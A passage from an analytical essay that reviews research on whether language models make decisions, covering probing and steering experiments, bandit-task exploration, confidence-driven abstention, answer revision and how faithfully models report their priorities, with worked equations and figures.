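Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore removed the information to test whether a model's predictions depended on it. They trained a probe on the language model BERT, deleted the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new linear probe could beat guessing. Probes identified whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet deleting that information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words almost unchanged (94.0 per cent before, 94.2 after). Deleting information about broad parts of speech reduced it from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, whereas deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers,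 so the experiment shows only that its predictions didn't depend on them at the point where the researchers removed them.

A probe can also rely on a mixture of information that the model uses and information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B is processing a true statement. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 per cent of outputs. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent.

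Han and colleagues used steering to test whether the model relied on the information in their puzzles, but the test failed. They pushed the activations at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate. As a check, they did this where the model was about to give its answer, and none of 400 answers changed. Because steering had no effect on the answer even there, it can't show whether an earlier state matters, and they draw no conclusion from it.

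They then replaced all the layer-20 activations at the token before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model named the other candidate next in 70.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random place in the same text. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without any replacement. The activations at that token therefore strongly affected the next name but had almost no effect on the final answer. The first result is almost inevitable, however, because activations just before a name have to encode that name. The model could also still read the puzzle and the rest of its reasoning, which may have kept the final answer from changing.

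### Which early readings are at risk

Probes that read one token at a time while a model discusses several candidates are the most likely to pick up the next word rather than the decision. The same problem may also affect results in which a probe's accuracy jumps late. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model determine whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. Their probe's accuracy stayed near 50 per cent until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90 per cent. The model may have worked out the answer at that moment, but it was also about to write it, so the probe may have been reading the next word.

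Words already in the text can also distort a reading. The activation oracle that Jo used on the car-wash question answered "walk" in 12 of 13 cases where "walk" was the only option mentioned nearby. Jo excludes these cases from the main evidence and relies on those where both options appeared.

Readings taken before the model has written any candidate are much safer. Cox and colleagues took their readings at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", where the next word starts the reasoning. They also shuffled the option letters, so the probes had to predict the content of the answer instead of a letter. The problem doesn't directly affect the tool-call probes that Esakkiraja and colleagues used before the first word of reasoning, or the early predictions that Boppana and colleagues made on easy questions.

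Forced answering avoids the problem because it needs no probe. This is the better reason to think that the commitment boundary found by Scalena and colleagues may be safe. Han and colleagues suggest that it may be safe because it comes from multiple-choice questions where the answer letter rarely appears early, but three of the four question sets Scalena and colleagues used were mathematics or logic puzzles.

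The two-probe control works only where the next mention and the final answer differ. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a similar control, which compares a model's information about a hidden process with its predictions of the next token. For one of the 40 processes, the two were linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could tell them apart. Likewise, if a model only ever names the candidate it ends up choosing, the next mention always matches the final answer, and the control can't separate them.

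Even when a probe detects something other than the next word, it may not be detecting a decision. When Cox and colleagues applied the logit lens to the directions their probes had found, the top words were general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than answer labels. The model may have detected something that usually determines the answer without having decided on one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also warns that an answer can be readable early even if the model would not give it at that point.

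*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claiming that a model has planned a word. The model's representation of the word must cause the model both to write the word later and to write a lead-up that suits it. Claude's rhyming couplet met both conditions, since suppressing the representation of "rabbit" changed the end of the line and the words before it.

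## Bandit choices: whether models act on their uncertainty

An observer can calculate entropy or a margin from any model's output, even Blockhead's, without learning whether the uncertainty affects what the model does. Suppose two models each give their best answer a probability of .6. One always answers, while the other asks for help whenever this probability falls below .7. Only the second model's uncertainty affects what it does next. Such an effect is better evidence of deciding than the entropy or margin alone, because it bears on the sensitivity and causal-role tests. A correlation between uncertainty and behaviour isn't enough to show this effect, since a hard question could make a model both less sure and more likely to ask for help.

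### Feelings of rightness

People seem to use uncertainty when they choose whether to keep thinking. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023), 40 students judged 48 syllogisms twice. They first answered as fast as they could and rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely that answer was to be right, which psychologists call a feeling of rightness. They then answered again with no time limit.

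Students tended to spend longer on the second answer when the rating was lower, with an average within-person correlation of −.44. Ratings averaged 3.86 when students went on to change their answer and 5.35 when they kept it.

The researchers also slowed the mouse during half of the first answers, which added about three seconds. The ratings barely changed (5.10 with the slow mouse, 5.12 without), so the feeling seems to depend on how easily an answer comes to mind, not on how long it takes to give. But because the feeling didn't change, the experiment couldn't test whether it controls rethinking, and a hard syllogism might produce both a weak feeling and a long second attempt.

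### Two slot machines

Bandit tasks are another way to study how a player uses uncertainty, because they give the player a reason to reduce it. The player chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown average payoffs. A player who always picks the machine that has paid best so far may never find out that another one is better.

Players can explore in two ways. In directed exploration, they favour the machine they know less about. In random exploration, their choices become noisier. A simple model gives the log-odds of picking the less familiar machine as

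ln(P / (1 − P)) = (D + B) / N

D is how much more that machine has paid on average, B is a bonus for being less familiar, and N is the amount of noise. Suppose the less familiar machine has paid 4 points less on average and N is 4. Without a bonus, the player picks it 27 per cent of the time. A bonus of 4 raises this to 50 per cent. Doubling the noise without a bonus raises it to 38 per cent, and no amount of noise could raise it above 50. Noise in this model works like a language model's sampling temperature.

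Psychologists use the horizon task to separate directed from random exploration. As *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes it, the player first makes four instructed choices, which reveal either two payoffs from each machine or one from one machine and three from the other. The player then makes either one or six free choices. When the player has seen more payoffs from one machine, *CogBench* (2024) counts picking the other as directed exploration. When the player has seen two from each, it counts picking the machine with the lower average payoff as random exploration.

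Players know the same amount at the first free choice in both versions, but information is worth more when there are more choices left. Suppose machine A always gives 50 points, and machine B gives the same number every time, which is equally likely to be 40 or 58. For a single choice, A is better by 1 point on average. With six choices, a player who tries B once and then keeps whichever machine is better earns 319 points on average, compared with 300 for always choosing A.

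People respond to this difference. In *CogJev* (2026), they picked the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. Minitaur, a language model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, picked the machine labelled F on all 800 trials. Its choices didn't depend on anything it had learned about the machines, though someone who saw only those choices might call it confident.

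*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) kept the prompt the same and found that switching on the models' written reasoning shifted them towards a human-like mix of random and directed exploration. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the reasoning might help in other ways, such as reminding the model to try both machines.

A model may also write that it intends to explore and then not do so. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a language model rated how strongly other models' reasoning expressed an intention to explore. Without tools, these ratings did not detectably correlate with how rare the models' choices were or how much those choices differed from earlier ones. Both correlations became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. Reasoning also made the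 models explore less, the opposite of its effect with slot machines, so its effect seems to depend on the task.

### Declining to answer

Declining to answer is a simpler way to act on uncertainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked four language models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They calculated each model's confidence from the probability of its chosen option, after adjusting the temperature to improve calibration. Then they asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

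GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. Its confidence in the first round helped to predict which ones, approximately according to

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − .77) / .2))

where C is confidence. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of .77. At .57 it would abstain 73 per cent of the time, and at .97 it would still abstain 27 per cent of the time. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question did, which makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the link.

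But GPT-4o did not use its confidence very efficiently when choosing which questions to answer. It got 63.7 per cent of all questions right in the first round, and only 69.1 per cent of those it chose to answer in the second. On a separate set of questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of .90. If confidence followed a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, answering only the 43 per cent of questions it was most confident about would give an accuracy of about 94 per cent. The second prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so the model may have abstained for reasons other than low confidence.

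To test whether confidence plays a causal role in abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's activations just before the answer on two sets of 25 questions, one where its best answer was much more probable than abstaining and one where the two were close, and used the difference as the steering direction. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28.2 per cent of the time without steering, 66.5 per cent under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent under the strongest push towards high confidence.

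This direction clearly affects abstention, but it may not represent confidence. It came from activations at the last token before the answer, on questions where the model could already abstain, so it might partly encode whether the model is about to write "5" or the number of a real answer, just as a probe may detect the next word.

In a mediation analysis, Kumaran and colleagues attributed 67 per cent of the effect of steering to probability moving between abstention and the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5, the abstention option, was more probable than every real answer. The shift in probability is therefore almost the same thing as the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain. A steering direction taken from the first round, when the model couldn't abstain, would be a better test.

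### Instructions and penalties

In another experiment, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose option 5, which now meant asking a better-informed model for help. GPT-4o asked for help more often when the threshold was higher and when its confidence in the first round had been lower. The two effects were about equally large.

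This is good evidence for the sensitivity test, because the questions stayed the same while the reason to ask for help changed. The link with confidence is still a correlation, since the experimenters controlled only the threshold. The steering result makes it more plausible that confidence matters, but steering may also have changed the tendency to abstain.

GPT-4o also followed a different rule from the one in the prompt. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or ask for help was about

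T = 1.80C − 97.6

with both T and C in percentages. At a confidence of 80 per cent, T is about 46 per cent, so the model asked for help half the time when its measured confidence was well above the threshold. Gemma rarely asked for help under the original prompt. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used one that made it always ask for help at a threshold of 100 per cent.

The models also rated their confidence in words in a separate step, and these ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the answer probabilities. Yet the ratings were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares reported confidence with both correctness and later abstention, and reaches a similar conclusion.

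Self-reported confidence is not always a better guide than entropy to what a model will do. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), models could answer a question or hand it to a teammate. In most cases, the entropy of a model's original answer was more closely related to these choices than to its self-reported confidence, even after the researchers accounted for surface signs of difficulty. The researchers did not manipulate entropy, so this result shows only that it correlates with the choices.

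Models may find it harder to act on their uncertainty when they have to work out the threshold themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering with a probability p of being correct is then worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p)λ > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

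The threshold is .5 when the penalty is 1 and .99 when it is 100. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the models abstained about equally often at every penalty. At high penalties, they lost many more points than they would have if their reported confidence had determined which questions they answered. A model can therefore report its uncertainty without using it to decide whether to answer.

### Changing an answer

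Experimenters can hide a language model's first answer when they ask it to reconsider, whereas people usually remember theirs. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then presented advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. Gemma could see its first answer in half the conditions, and in the others the experimenters replaced it with "xx".

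Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when it couldn't see the first one and 13.1 per cent when it could. Random sampling could account for some of the changes. A model that gives two answers probabilities of .88 and .12 and samples twice will change its answer 2 × .88 × .12 = 21 per cent of the time without reconsidering. But the difference between the conditions shows that seeing its own answer made the model more likely to keep it, although that answer contained no new evidence about the city.

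The advice gave Gemma a better reason to change its answer. For an ideal reasoner, independent advice that is 70 per cent accurate should raise the log-odds of an answer by ln(.7 / .3), or about .85, if it agrees and lower them by the same amount if it disagrees. A confidence of .80 should therefore rise to .90 or fall to .63. Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement compared with agreement, so its final answers responded to reasons but not in proportion to their strength. The experimenters changed the advice and the visibility of the first answer, not the model's initial confidence, so these effects don't show that confidence itself controlled the changes.

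### Priorities that models only partly report

A model may weigh reasons consistently without being able to identify which one mattered most. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models, each with and without thinking, choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on every attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

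For each model, setting and theme, the researchers fitted a rule for the probability of choosing option A:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + Σ βₖdₖ

Here dₖ is the number of levels by which A is better on attribute k, βₖ is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ is a general preference for A. Suppose safety has a weight of 1, efficacy has a weight of 0.8, and β₀ is 0. If A is one level better on safety, two levels worse on efficacy and otherwise equal, the log-odds are 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the model chooses A about 35 per cent of the time.

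The fitted rules predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems. The models also said which attribute had mattered most, but their answer matched the attribute with the largest contribution under the rule only 61.0 per cent of the time. In many mismatches, the top two contributions were nearly equal. When the researchers used the rule to explain the choice each model actually made, the attribute the model named differed from the largest contributor in 42 per cent of cases where the top two contributions were closest and 11 per cent where they were furthest apart.

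Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the attribute identified by the rule differed from the one the model had named, and removed one attribute at a time to see which had more influence. Removing the attribute identified by the rule changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for the one the model had named. Some of these choices might have changed anyway, since two responses to the same problem, sometimes with the options or attributes in a different order, disagreed about 27 per cent of the time. But this is unlikely to explain the difference between the two rates.

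Freedman and Toni call these priorities "superficial beliefs", after the philosophical view that having a belief depends on stable patterns of behaviour, not on internal architecture. The results support the sensitivity test, because changing the attributes changed the choices. They also show that an even split between two options can reflect competing reasons, unlike an even split between "big" and "large". But they don't show what role any internal state played in causing the choices, because Blockhead could produce the same pattern if its store contained the right replies.
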